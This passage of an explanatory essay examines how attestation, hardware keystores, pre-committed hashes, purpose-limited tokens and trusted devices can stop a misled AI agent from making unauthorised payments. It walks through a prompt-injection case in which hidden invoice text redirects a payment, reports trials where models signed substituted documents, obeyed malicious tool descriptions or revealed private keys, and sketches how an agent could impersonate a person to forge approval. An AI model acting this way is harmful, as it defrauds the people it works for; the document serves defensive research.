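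### What a Mac can show

Many coding agents run on Macs, which App Attest did not support until macOS 27, the 2026 version. On Macs, but not on iPhones, App Attest attaches a policy to each key. The policy requires System Integrity Protection and Full Security, a setting under which the Mac verifies the integrity of its operating system. The policy appears in the certificate, and Apple instructs servers to trust a Mac's key only if the policy has one exact value.

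The bank can learn whether System Integrity Protection is on because the Enclave enforces the key's policy and the bank receives a signed answer. An app on the Mac cannot reliably check this itself. In Apple's example, a fraudster turns the protection off, modifies an app and then modifies the part of macOS that handles App Attest. The attestation that reaches the server still shows that the protection is off. The example also suggests that the app's identity comes from macOS, and that the evidence about it is only as reliable as the system's protection.

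App Attest can't attest the payment key from the previous section, because it attests only keys that it creates itself, and the company created the payment key separately with a fingerprint rule. Countersign, the prototype approval app that Breckenridge and colleagues built, works around this on iPhones. Its attested key signs the public half of a second Enclave key that does require a biometric. A Mac mediator could presumably do the same. The bank would then be relying on the app's claim that the second key requires a fingerprint, and it could trust that claim only as long as the app is unaltered. On Android, the hardware certifies the requirement.

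Apple also warns that not every type of program can use App Attest. Anyone building a mediator that runs in the background, or from the command line as many coding agents do, has to first check whether App Attest supports it.

Apple has a separate scheme, Managed Device Attestation, for Macs that an organisation administers centrally. It has been available on Apple silicon since macOS 14. The organisation's management server or certificate authority receives evidence that can establish the device's identity and show that a key is bound to its hardware. An employer can use this evidence to check whether a machine is one of its own, but a bank would benefit only if it accepted the employer's certificates. The evidence describes the device, so it does not show the employer which program requested the payment signature.

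### Binding a payment record to a quote

None of these attestation schemes was designed for records of what an agent did. Sokolov tried to connect attestation to such records. In his design, the agent's software writes a signed "action evidence package" for each action, recording the action, who authorised it and the outcome. Because the same software performs the action and writes the record, he ties the record to a TPM quote.

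The quote is tied to the outcome through a field called qualifying data, which the TPM signs along with the registers. Sokolov hashed the recorded outcome, combined the hash with a fresh nonce and put the result in that field. If anyone later changes the outcome in the record, say from account A to account B, its hash changes and the record no longer matches the quote.

He ran this on one workstation with `swtpm`, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up extended registers 0 to 3. Register 3 held a digest representing the AI model, so a change of model would show in the quote. A small program acted as the verifier and checked the signature, the nonce and the registers. He then tried four cases.

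| What Sokolov presented | Result |
|---|---|
| The expected registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested: the signature is valid but the registers don't match |
| The first quote again, after the verifier had issued a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome together with the first quote | Rejected |

The verdict has two parts. The first is "attested", "contested" or "expired". The second is based on the action record and the company's policy, and is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". Of the nine possible pairs, Sokolov is most interested in "contested" with "authorised", where the wrong software produced a log that complies with the policy. He constructed his record to be authorised, so the experiment covered three of the nine pairs.

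The results show that the protocol works as designed, but not whether it would resist an attacker. A simulated TPM keeps its attestation key in ordinary software, so someone in control of the workstation could take the key and sign any quote. The digest in register 3 was also a placeholder, not the hash of a real model file.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an IETF draft (Sokolov, 2026), describes an August 2026 test in which Sokolov replaced his small verifier with Veraison, an open-source one, and kept the imitation TPM. Veraison accepted the good state and rejected two altered quotes, one with a different outcome in the registers and one with a single byte changed. But although the protocol included a nonce, Veraison's unmodified TPM component never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had issued, so a replayed quote could have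 passed. Sokolov did not submit a replayed quote, and the component is reference code, not a production service.

### From "this software was loaded" to "this payment was right"

Suppose every check passes. The company's machine has a real TPM, the operating system measured the mediator before starting it, the nonce is fresh and the quote covers the order. The agent then reads the invoice with the white text and requests a payment of 4,800 euros to account B.

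The white text is data in a document, so no register records it, and obeying it changes no program file. The measurements are the same for this payment as for a legitimate one, so attestation cannot distinguish them, however good the hardware is. The payment fails only if the mediator checks the account number against the supplier's real one.

Attestation can show the bank that the mediator that started is the one containing that comparison. This is useful because the bank, or an auditor it trusts, could examine one version carefully and then recognise it by its hash on thousands of customers' machines. But a reference value identifies a version without showing that it is free of mistakes. Also, the list of suppliers changes whenever one is added, so a fixed reference value for the list would soon be out of date.

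Sokolov's draft uses a supplier payment as its example. A person approves a mandate to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline, and the relying party checks the order against the mandate and against a list of actions already used. If the mandate left out the account number, an order to pay a different account could be treated as both authorised and attested. The draft acknowledges that a hardware TPM would prove only that a digest went into the quote. Whether the record is true depends on the program that wrote it.

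### Old measurements under a fresh signature

A nonce shows that the TPM signed recently, but not that the measurements are recent. Most of them date from when the machine started. If the company's PC starts on Monday and an attacker exploits a flaw in the running operating system on Wednesday, a quote on Friday will still pass, because it combines a new nonce with register values from Monday. Fedorkow and colleagues say attestation aims to show that software was authentic and unmodified when the device started, and they leave continuous checking of running software to other researchers.

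The phone schemes have the same gap, and Breckenridge and colleagues work out how long it lasts on each platform for their own app. An Android key certificate records the system's state when the app created the key, and Apple issues an App Attest attestation once. Both remain valid even if an attacker later compromises the operating system's core. On Android, the researchers request a new Play Integrity verdict with every approval, which shortens the exposed period to the time since the phone last started. They found no equivalent on the iPhone, where the period starts at enrolment and could last for years.

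A service can detect some changes made to a device after attestation. Unlocking an Android phone's bootloader makes its keys unusable, according to the software developer A-SIT Plus. On a Mac, the policy attached to an App Attest key might stop the key from signing if someone later turns off System Integrity Protection, though Apple's description covers only the moment of attestation. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running system without changing these settings would trigger neither safeguard.

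Even continuous measurement would leave a short interval in which changes go undetected. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's state can always change just after it produces evidence, and that the relying party can only choose how old the evidence may be. A bank might reasonably demand a new quote for every 4,800-euro payment, but it would gain little if the machine has not restarted since spring, because the startup measurements in the quote would still date from then.

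### The model and its output

The usual measurements cover start-up code and its settings. An AI model is a large data file that a program opens later, so the evidence covers it only if the builder arranges to have it hashed. Sokolov says that not all deployments do this. Often the company could not hash the model anyway, because the office agent sends its text to a model on the provider's servers. A TPM in the office cannot access those files, so evidence about them would have to come from attestation of the servers.

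Even if the bank knew exactly which model had run, an auditor who later gave that model the same invoice might get a different answer, because models commonly generate each word partly at random. The outcome would still be tied to the quote, since the tie covers the answer that the software recorded, but the auditor could not check that record by repeating the run.

To restore that chance, Sokolov would measure the model, the settings for the random choice, and the exact starting state of the random number generator. Even then, the arithmetic has to run in the same order. Computers round after each step, so in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order on the second run, the model can choose a different word.

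The bank doesn't need all this to decide on a payment, because it can see the order. Repeatability matters more in a dispute, when the company wants to know whether account B came from the model, the invoice or a tampered program.

### What the evidence gives away

Attestation evidence can also help attackers and reduce privacy. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns which firmware a device runs can choose attacks suited to it. If the device signs all its evidence with one key, two services that compare the evidence can tell they are dealing with the same device. Fedorkow and colleagues accept that routers can be identified this way, because their owners want to identify them, and limit their method to uses where privacy is not a concern.

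An office agent deals with banks, suppliers and web shops, and its owner may not want them to pool their records. One remedy is direct anonymous attestation, in which the device proves that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. Baskaran and colleagues propose that their Android agents use a separate pseudonym for each publisher whose content they read. App Attest keys belong to one app on one device.

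Replacing details with hashes does not always hide them. Sokolov warns in a draft that someone who can guess a supplier and an amount can test the guess against the hash. If a record held only those two fields, with 1,000 plausible suppliers and amounts up to 10,000 euros, counted to the cent, an ordinary computer could hash all billion combinations in minutes. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it prevents this.

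### Whose certificates the bank has to believe

Every check described so far ultimately relies on a certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof. For phones and Macs, that certificate belongs to Apple or Google. Either company can refuse to attest a device, and Breckenridge and colleagues add that an outage of the company's servers stops new enrolments. Anyone who extracts a genuine attestation key from a device can sign false evidence until the vendor revokes the key.

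Outsiders cannot easily review how the vendor makes its decision. In the forum thread *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, a developer asked how the service recognises an altered app. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, did not know and said the *Apple Platform Security* guide appeared to have no information on App Attest.

Google changed its root certificate in 2026. According to *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation (2026)*, from the app security vendor Protectt.ai, a server that does not trust both the old root and the new one rejects most modern phones. The old root used RSA and the new one uses the elliptic curve P-384, and both belong to the families of cryptography that came into doubt in December 2026. Someone who could compute a root's private key could certify that any key on any computer was in genuine hardware, and the bank's check would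 succeed.

A verifier can rely less on the manufacturer by storing the keys of particular devices. The Auditor app for Android, described on attestation.app, pairs two devices and then checks against what it recorded at pairing. A bank could similarly enrol the company's machine at a branch. It would recognise that machine afterwards without asking Apple or Google again, but at enrolment it would still need someone to vouch that the key was in the chip.

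## If the key cannot be copied, can an agent still be led to misuse it?

An attacker who wants 4,800 euros in account B doesn't need the company's private key if the company's own agent will request the signature. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, a term decades older than AI agents. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

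### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

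Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in its own directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

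In Hardy's account, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A customer who wanted output in a certain file would have to pass the compiler a capability they already held for that file, rather than just its name.

The office agent has the same problem. The company gives it the authority to request payments, and it gets an account number from a stranger's invoice. Once both are in one payment order, nothing in the order shows that they came from different sources.

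With capabilities, the company would keep a record for each supplier and give the agent a reference to the record for account A, so the agent would not write account numbers. This would stop the attack in the running example, because the white text in the invoice can contain the digits of account B but can't supply a reference that the company never created. An agent with references to fifty suppliers could still pay the wrong one. When a supplier really does change banks, someone other than the agent has to update the record.

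### Redirecting the payment

Suppose the company's key is in a TPM or an HSM, the agent can request signatures through an ordinary tool, and nothing checks the payee.

1. The mediator opens a session with the hardware and receives a handle for the payment key.
2. The employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice.
3. The agent reads the invoice, follows the white text and composes an order for 4,800 euros to account B.
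4. The agent calls the signing tool. The session is valid, and the agent has permission to use the tool.
5. The hardware signs the order's hash and returns the signature.
6. The bank verifies the signature with the company's public key and pays account B.

The private key never leaves the hardware, and no component malfunctions. Attestation would not reveal the attack, so something has to check the account number against the supplier's real one before step 5.

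Sambrook and Sovio built a system to make such comparisons and, in their August 2026 study, measured what happens with and without it. They call the keystore (the device or program that holds the keys) the deputy. It has full authority to sign and carries out any request that arrives through a valid session.

### Five layers in front of the key

Their agent reaches the keystore through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. A signing request must pass through five layers.

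1. The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance. The agent's entry lists the tools it may use, and an unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. Each turn of the conversation gets a short session with its own encryption key. The session is tied to the agent's identity, its permissions, a limit on signatures and the user's exact request. The system fixes that request before the agent reads anything from outside, so the agent can't rewrite it afterwards. In the tests a session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures.
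3. Fixed rules check the tool, the number of signatures left, whether the session contains outside material, and whether the document matches a hash that the operator recorded earlier. No AI model takes part in these checks.
4. A second language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. It receives a short structured description of the action, with items such as the file's name and size, but neither the document's text nor the agent's explanation. Whatever this judge concludes, a person has to approve any request that it has not blocked if the session contains outside material or if the operator recorded no hash.
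5. The keystore signs.

Only the fifth layer is hardware, and the other four are ordinary software. Sambrook and Sovio assume the attacker does not control the core of the operating system. An attacker who did could skip the four software layers and send requests straight to the keystore. Their results therefore apply to an agent misled on an otherwise uncompromised machine.

Even there, the agent must not be able to record the hash itself, so the designers kept that function off its list of tools. The key used through the agent must also be unavailable by any other route. Their hardware can serve Git, a tool for managing code, through a direct connection that bypasses the first four layers, so they advise giving Git a separate key and keeping that connection off any machine where the agent can run commands.

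The system sets the mark for outside material automatically when the agent fetches a web page, but not when it reads a local file, on the assumption that the operator controls local files. An invoice that an employee saved from an email is a local file, but it contains a stranger's text. The operator can set the mark by hand for such a session, but has to remember to do so.

### Committing to the payment first

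The hash comparison in the third layer is the main defence against a substituted document. For the invoice it would work as follows.

1. The employee takes the account number from the company's supplier file and the amount from the purchase order. A program that the agent cannot control composes the payment order *m*, for 4,800 euros to account A.
2. That program computes *c* = *H*(*m*) and gives *c* to the mediator.
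3. Only now does the agent start work and open the invoice.
4. The agent asks for a signature on an order *m*′.
5. The mediator computes *H*(*m*′) and passes the order to the key only if *H*(*m*′) = *c*.

If the agent has followed the white text, *m*′ names account B. The hash of *m*′ then differs from *c*, and the mediator refuses the order in less than a millisecond. The mediator doesn't have to detect a prompt injection or interpret the invoice. However persuasive the hidden text was, the attacker cannot feasibly make the two hashes match.

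The method works only if step 2 comes before step 3. If the program computed *c* from an order that the agent had already filled in, it would commit the company to account B. Sambrook and Sovio regard this timing as the part of their method that other systems can reuse. One of their examples is committing to an amount and a recipient before an agent reads an invoice.

Their mediator holds only one commitment at a time, and a new one replaces the old. If it held commitments for a whole batch of documents, an attacker could get the agent to submit the wrong document from that batch, and the mediator would still find a matching hash.

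An exact hash is inconvenient for payments because a correct order for account A also fails if the agent writes the date in another format or adds a reference number. A company would probably prefer to commit to the account number and the amount and have the mediator compare only those two fields. The mediator would then have to parse the order exactly as the bank does. Otherwise, if an order had two account fields, the mediator could check one while the bank paid the other.

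The method also makes the agent less useful. By the end of step 1, the employee has found the right account and amount, which is much of the work of paying an invoice carefully.

### What the tests measured

Sambrook and Sovio took their attack wording from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Their agents signed contracts and similar files, not payments. Two of the four attacks asked the agent to sign a different document, one asked it to sign an extra document before the real task, and one asked it to read out the private key. Pairing each attack with three ordinary tasks gave 12 scenarios. Each of three models ran every scenario four times with the five layers on and four times without them, for 144 trials in each condition.

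For the three signing attacks, "without" meant that the keystore stayed in place and only the checks were off, so those trials measured whether protecting the key is enough to prevent misuse. For the attack on the key itself, it meant that there was no keystore and the agent could reach a file containing the key, so those trials measured whether moving the key out of reach prevents its theft. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

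| Attack | Baseline setup | Attacks that worked in the baseline | With all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substituted document | Keystore on, checks off | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Sign an extra document first | Keystore on, checks off | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |
| All attacks | Both setups together | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

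The two 22.2% figures match by coincidence. The overall rate of 18.1% is easy to misread because it averages a setup with a keystore and one without. When the key was protected but nobody checked the agent's requests, the rate was 18 of 108, or 16.7%. In those 108 trials, the keystore made no difference to whether the agent signed the wrong thing, and the hash comparison brought the rate to zero. In the other 36, removing the key file was enough by itself.

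The baseline rates are weak evidence of how often a real office agent would fall for such an attack, because the instructions in both modes made the models unusually obedient by telling them to follow everything they read. The rates also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-72B signed a substituted document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed one in only 1 of 24 but revealed the key in 6 of 12. The third model, gpt-oss-120b, had a rate of 14.6%, compared with 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting service. A fourth, Minimax-M27, followed only 1 of 48 injections. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the totals because a model that refuses the attack unaided cannot be used to test the layers.

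Zero successes in 144 trials gives a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 2.6%. The trials repeat the same 12 scenarios, so this interval is a poor guide to untested attacks. The mechanism is better evidence, because a substituted document has a different hash no matter what the attacker wrote to cause the substitution.

The same comparison also worked against an attack in which the attacker controls a tool's description rather than a document the agent reads. Sambrook and Sovio wrote three such descriptions for signing tools. With the checks off, one model signed the attacker's file in 9 of 9 trials, another in 8 of 9, and the third in none. With a hash recorded in advance, no model obtained a wrong signature in any trial.

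The main tests, including the attack trials, ran on SoftHSMv2, the software imitation of a keystore, rather than on a physical chip. The integration tests also passed on a real TPM, and the researchers argue that the attack results would be the same there because the checks run outside the keystore. This argument is convincing for substituted documents. In the key-theft trials, the agent found no key file to read through its tools, but this did not show that the key would be safe from malware searching the machine, which is the protection a real chip is supposed to add.

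### Ordinary work and delay

A system that refused everything would also score zero, so Sambrook and Sovio gave the agents four legitimate tasks. The models completed all 20 task runs they attempted. In four more runs, two with the layers on and two with them off, gpt-oss-120b read an email and stopped before signing, so the layers were not the cause. Only 10 of the 20 completed runs had the layers on, which is a small sample for judging how often the system would interfere with legitimate work. The tasks were also simple, such as reading and signing a contract.

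The added delay is small for a payment. With a hash recorded and the judge switched off, a request took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and about 350 on the TPM, 341 of them spent signing. The judge added about a second. A TPM is much slower when many agents share it. With 20 agents signing at once, a signature took 31 seconds on average, and 67 of 100 requests failed because their sessions expired or they had used up their limits. This would matter to a company running many agents on one chip, but an office that pays a few invoices a day would hardly notice.

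### When nobody can name the payment in advance

Often the employee asks for something less definite, such as "pay whatever invoices came in this week". Nobody knows the payees and amounts until the agent has read the invoices, so there is no order to hash beforehand. Sambrook and Sovio give the example of a coding agent that must find and fix a bug and then sign the result, which does not exist when the work begins.

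The judge in the fourth layer could not be relied on in these cases. It stopped crude substitutions but failed against an attacker who adapted to it, and an open-ended request gave it nothing definite to compare the action with. In one set of runs with open-ended requests and misleading tool descriptions, the judge approved all 264 signing requests that reached it. Sambrook and Sovio report this as a central finding. They keep the judge only because each crude attack it blocks saves a person an interruption.

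The effective defense in those runs was the rule that a person must approve any request without a recorded hash. With the layers off, two models signed the attacker's file in 87% and 100% of 30 trials each, but neither signed it in any trial with the rule on.

But no person took part. In the attack runs, the request for approval went unanswered until it expired, and the system treated that as a refusal. In the legitimate version of the same task, the test program approved the request automatically. The zero therefore means that the system stopped and asked. The experiment did not test whether an employee who is shown 4,800 euros and a row of digits would notice that the digits belong to account B. Sambrook and Sovio warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them, but their prototype does not limit how many it sends.

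A company can also commit to limits instead of an exact order, such as a list of suppliers' accounts and a ceiling of 5,000 euros per payment, before the agent opens any mail. The order for account B would then fail without interrupting anyone, but an inflated invoice from the real supplier would pass if it stayed under the ceiling. Sambrook and Sovio write that the guarantee is only as strong as what the operator commits to before the agent acts.

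### The Bybit theft

The largest real case in which protected keys were used to approve a falsified transaction involved people, not an AI agent. On or about February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

The money was in a cold wallet, which the owner keeps offline. Moving it required approval from at least three people. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Bybit used a Ledger, a hardware device that stores cryptocurrency keys. The signers prepared and approved transfers using Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another organisation.

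The attackers targeted the web application. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes the findings of Safe's investigation with the security company Mandiant. On February 4 the attackers broke into a Safe developer's Mac after the developer downloaded a malicious project. They then hijacked the developer's active Amazon cloud sessions, which let them avoid the second login step. The forensic company Sygnia found that they used this access to inject a script aimed at Bybit's wallet, according to an interim report described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

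*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the script did. For other customers the application worked normally. When a Bybit signer opened what looked like a routine transfer, the script saved a copy, replaced it with a different transaction and sent that one for signature. It then restored the original in the application's records, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. Once the attackers had three valid signatures, they submitted the substituted transaction themselves. It replaced the code that controlled the wallet with their own, and they emptied the wallet.

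None of these investigations describes the theft of a signing key, and the attackers didn't need one. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the wallet's contracts, the programs on the blockchain that check signatures. Those programs correctly verified that the right people had signed. Requiring three signers didn't help, because all three relied on the same altered web page. In the office example, the company could require three employees' fingerprints for each payment, and all three would still approve account B if the mediator's screen showed account A.

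Communications of the ACM quotes an analyst who says that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues also fault the signers, but their reconstruction makes the mistake easier to understand. Only some hardware wallets show the separate fields of such a transaction, and the researchers did not know whether the signers' wallets did. Even with the fields visible, the transaction's main content was a long string of characters that a person cannot read. The most telling difference from a normal transfer was the operation type, which was 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction of that type in January. A trusted display, which an attacker cannot alter, would have been of limited use if it showed only this information.

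Computers could have caught the difference more reliably. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted a record whose signature did not match its transaction, and they confirmed that the server now rejects such records. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against the company's policy. A rule that this wallet may only send money to Bybit's own accounts would have stopped the theft, just as comparing account numbers stops the payment to account B. The service would have had to hold one of the required keys and refuse to sign, because the wallet accepted a signed transaction from anyone and monitoring alone could not have stopped the attackers from submitting theirs.

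A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken transfer, but cryptocurrency is harder to recover. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more. Together, these amounts are about 5% of the loss.

Rivas and colleagues mainly criticize the wallet itself. Bybit needed it to transfer funds, but it could run any instruction three people had signed, including one that replaced its own code. With a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, the signers could not have handed over control, and the details on their screens could have been readable.

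### Keys that can do less

An ordinary payment key has the same mismatch. In *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) start with a person who asks an assistant to pay one invoice and has to hand over a credential that could empty the account. They distinguish two ways to limit what a secret can do.

In the first, which they call mediation, a trusted component refuses the wrong uses. Hardware keystores work this way. The standard interface for HSMs and smart cards attaches labels to each key, such as "may sign" or "may decrypt", and the device refuses any operation that the labels don't allow. The key itself could perform every operation, so anyone who gets past the device's check, or past the mediator's rules about payees, has the key's full power.

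In the second, confinement, the secret is mathematically incapable of the wrong uses. Someone who holds it, with no monitor present, still cannot feasibly produce a valid result outside its purpose. Mittal and Thakkar construct a payment token of this kind. Its purpose consists of a payee *M*, a maximum amount *C* and a period *T*. The token can pay amount *a* to payee *M*′ at time *t* only if

*M*′ = *M*, *a* ≤ *C* and *t* is within *T*

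The full version also lets *M*′ be a branch of *M*. For the invoice, the company would obtain a token with account A as *M*, 4,800 euros as *C* and this week as *T*, and give the agent that token instead of access to the payment key. An agent that followed the white text could not pay account B, and neither could a thief who copied the token.

The token works through a chain of signatures. The bank signs the purpose together with the holder's public key. To pass on a smaller permission, say 2,000 euros to the same payee, the holder signs a certificate with the narrower purpose and a new public key, and hands over the new private key. Whoever receives the payment checks that each purpose in the chain is no wider than the one before it, so widening a permission would require forging a signature. The payer must also sign with the last key in the chain, because otherwise a dishonest assistant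 could remove the final certificate and present the broader permission above it.

The chain does not stop anyone from using the token twice. A copy looks the same as the original, so a payee who keeps no records cannot tell whether someone has spent the token already. For this Mittal and Thakkar turn to a third approach, accountability, and borrow a technique from electronic cash. Each payment reveals two numbers,

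*r*₁ = *usd* + *a*₁ and *r*₂ = *sd* + *a*₂

computed modulo a large prime. Here *u* is a number that the bank can trace to the account that withdrew the token, *s* is another secret, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are random values fixed when the holder withdrew the token, and *d* is computed from the details of the payment. After one payment, *a*₁ and *a*₂ hide *u*. A second payment has a different *d* but the same random values, which cancel out when the bank subtracts one pair of numbers from the other:

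*u* = (*r*₁ − *r*₁′) / (*r*₂ − *r*₂′)

The bank can then identify the account behind the double payment. This is the company's account even if a thief or a misled agent spent the token the second time, so the company still has a reason to guard the token.

The Secure Enclave makes a powerful key hard to copy. A purpose-limited token is easy to copy, but it authorizes at most one payment to one payee. The token also moves the decisive check from the company's computer, which might be running malware, to the party accepting the payment, which has to support the scheme. Mittal and Thakkar offer a design, not a working service, and they prove the token's properties individually but not in combination.

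The company would also still need an account key to withdraw tokens, and that key can withdraw a token for any payee. If the agent chose the payee after reading the invoice, the white text could lead it to choose account B, and the token would then be mathematically bound to the attacker's choice. As with the hash, the company has to fix the purpose before the agent reads the invoice.

Someone also has to write the purpose correctly. Mittal and Thakkar count a scheme as secure only if an attacker can't find a use that the mechanism permits but the issuer didn't intend. In their example, a key meant to sign one project's software signs anything whose name begins with the project's name, so a malicious program with the right name gets a valid signature.

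Even a perfectly written purpose covers only what is visible in the payment. As Mittal and Thakkar point out, the same sum to the same merchant may settle an invoice or pay a bribe. If the supplier bills the company 4,800 euros for goods it never delivered, the payment still goes to account A, for the right amount and in the right week.

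## How can a service know that a person approved this particular action?

A person can approve payments that no rule covers, but the bank needs evidence of the approval, and it receives only data from the company's Mac. The Mac both shows the employee the request and reports the employee's answer, so an attacker who controls it can falsify both.

Researchers studied this problem before AI agents were common, because malware on a home computer can alter a bank transfer in the same way. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that an attacker controls.

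### A person, a dishonest computer and a server

The model includes a person, a computer, a server and a trusted device. The person can read, type, compare and remember any number of messages and can make up random values, but cannot do cryptography unaided. The attacker controls the computer completely. The trusted device can be a smart card with a reader, or just a printed sheet of codes.

The result depends on what the attacker can do on each channel between these parties. On an authentic channel, the attacker can read messages but not alter or forge them. On a confidential channel, the attacker can insert messages but not read the ones the parties send. A secure channel has both protections, and an insecure channel has neither. Basin and colleagues treat the computer's channels as insecure and all the others as secure.

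They prove that the person can send the server any message they like, in a way that shows who sent it, if and only if three conditions hold:

- The message has some route from the person to the server.
- The person and the device can communicate in at least one direction.
- The device can both receive and send.

Secrecy takes more. The person has to enter the message into the device itself, and the device needs a route to the server.

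A device with a small screen and no buttons can therefore protect a payment from alteration. Basin and colleagues give a protocol in which such a device shares a secret key with the server. For the invoice, the protocol would work like this.

1. The employee types the order for 4,800 euros to account A into the Mac.
2. The Mac passes the order to the device.
3. The device displays the order with a short code, which it computes from the order and the secret key.
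4. If the order is right, the employee types the code into the Mac.
5. The Mac sends the order and the code to the bank, which computes the code again and compares.

If the Mac gives the device an order for account B, the employee sees account B on the device's screen and doesn't type the code. If the Mac gives the device the right order and later sends the bank a different one, the code doesn't match it.

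Paper is enough when the person only has to choose from a fixed list. In code voting, one of the examples in the study, each voter gets a sheet with a random code for every candidate and types only the chosen candidate's code. A bank could send the company a similar sheet with a code for each approved supplier. Malware on the Mac couldn't switch the payment to another supplier because it wouldn't know that supplier's code. But it could still change the amount, and the bank would have to replace each code after its first use.

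### Why the agent's own machine is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues extended this work to AI agents. They define an "inalienable human-in-the-loop" protocol, in which an agent cannot take the person's place in approving its actions. They assume that the agent fully controls the machine in front of the person, perhaps because of prompt injection, and that the service is honest.

The protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that the service accepts an order if the person approves it and everyone follows the protocol. Approval-binding means that the service accepts an order only if the person was shown a request for that order and approved it.

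No complete protocol can prevent the agent from cheating if the only parties are a person, an agent-controlled machine and a service. The proof shows how the agent can cheat in any such protocol.

1. The protocol prescribes what the person does, such as which reply to type. The person starts with no secrets, so the replies depend only on the messages the person receives and on whether the person approves.
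2. The agent writes a program that follows the same instructions, which makes it a copy of the person's part in the protocol.
3. The agent registers with the bank and requests approval for 4,800 euros to account B. It delivers every message meant for the employee to the copy.
4. It tells the copy to approve and treats the copy's replies as the employee's.
5. All the bank's messages pass through the agent's machine, so the bank receives exactly what it would have received if a real person had approved. A complete protocol makes the bank accept in that case, so the bank accepts now.
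6. The employee never saw a request, and the bank has accepted an order that nobody approved.

Stronger algorithms would not help, because the agent doesn't break any cryptography. The proof holds even if the person can do cryptography in their head, because the agent can copy that too.

An ordinary password doesn't identify the payment the employee is approving. The employee could type it to approve a payment to account A, and the agent could attach it to an order for account B and reuse it next week. Basin and colleagues prove that a person who already shares two secret values with the server can use them to send it a secure message. But each value works only once, and people would typically read the values off a code sheet, which counts as a trusted device.

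A service could also set a puzzle that only people can solve, so that the agent could not make the copy in step 2. Breckenridge and colleagues note that traditional bot detection is increasingly ineffective against agents. Even a perfect puzzle would have the same weakness as the password, because the employee could solve it for one payment and the agent could use the answer for another.

### Two conditions on a trusted device

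Breckenridge and colleagues prove, however, that when the person has a trusted device the agent cannot control, a protocol with both properties exists if and only if the device meets two conditions.

- Between the person and the device, either the device can show the person something that the agent cannot read, or the person can tell the device something that the agent cannot forge.
- Between the device and the service, either the service can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the agent cannot forge.

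In the paper's notation, *H* is the human (not the hash function of earlier sections), *T* the trusted device and *S* the service. The label ℓ_TH describes the channel from *T* to *H*, and the other labels work the same way. A label can be "auth" for authentic, "conf" for confidential or "sec" for secure, and otherwise the channel is insecure or absent. The conditions are

(i) ℓ_TH ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ_HT ∈ {auth, sec}, and

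(ii) ℓ_ST ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ_TS ∈ {auth, sec}.

Both are necessary because if either fails, the agent can again use a copy. If (i) fails, the agent can read everything the device shows the employee and forge every reply, so it can run a copy of the employee and have the real device sign. If (ii) fails, the agent can run a copy of the device, and the bank will register the copy's key as the device's.

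The researchers prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing a protocol for each case. If the employee can send the device something unforgeable, the employee gives the order to the device and the device signs it. If the device has a screen that the agent cannot read, the device shows the order with a new random code. The employee types the code into the Mac, and the device signs only the order that belongs to that code. The device does not sign requests that the agent invents, because their codes match nothing in its memory.

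The device also has to register its public key with the bank. It can send the key over an authentic channel, or the bank can send it a secret over a confidential channel, which the device then uses to authenticate its key.

In all these protocols, the agent can still delay or drop messages and so prevent a payment the employee approved, but it cannot cause a payment the employee did not approve.

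### Why having a device does not settle it

A device with a perfect screen can still fail condition (ii). Its public key usually reaches the bank through the Mac, where the agent can replace it with its own. The bank would then register the agent's key instead of the device's, and the agent could sign for account B while the employee approved payments on the device. Attestation prevents this by showing the bank that the key came from a genuine device. Registering in person would also work, and the researchers allow the trusted party to be a place such as a bank branch.

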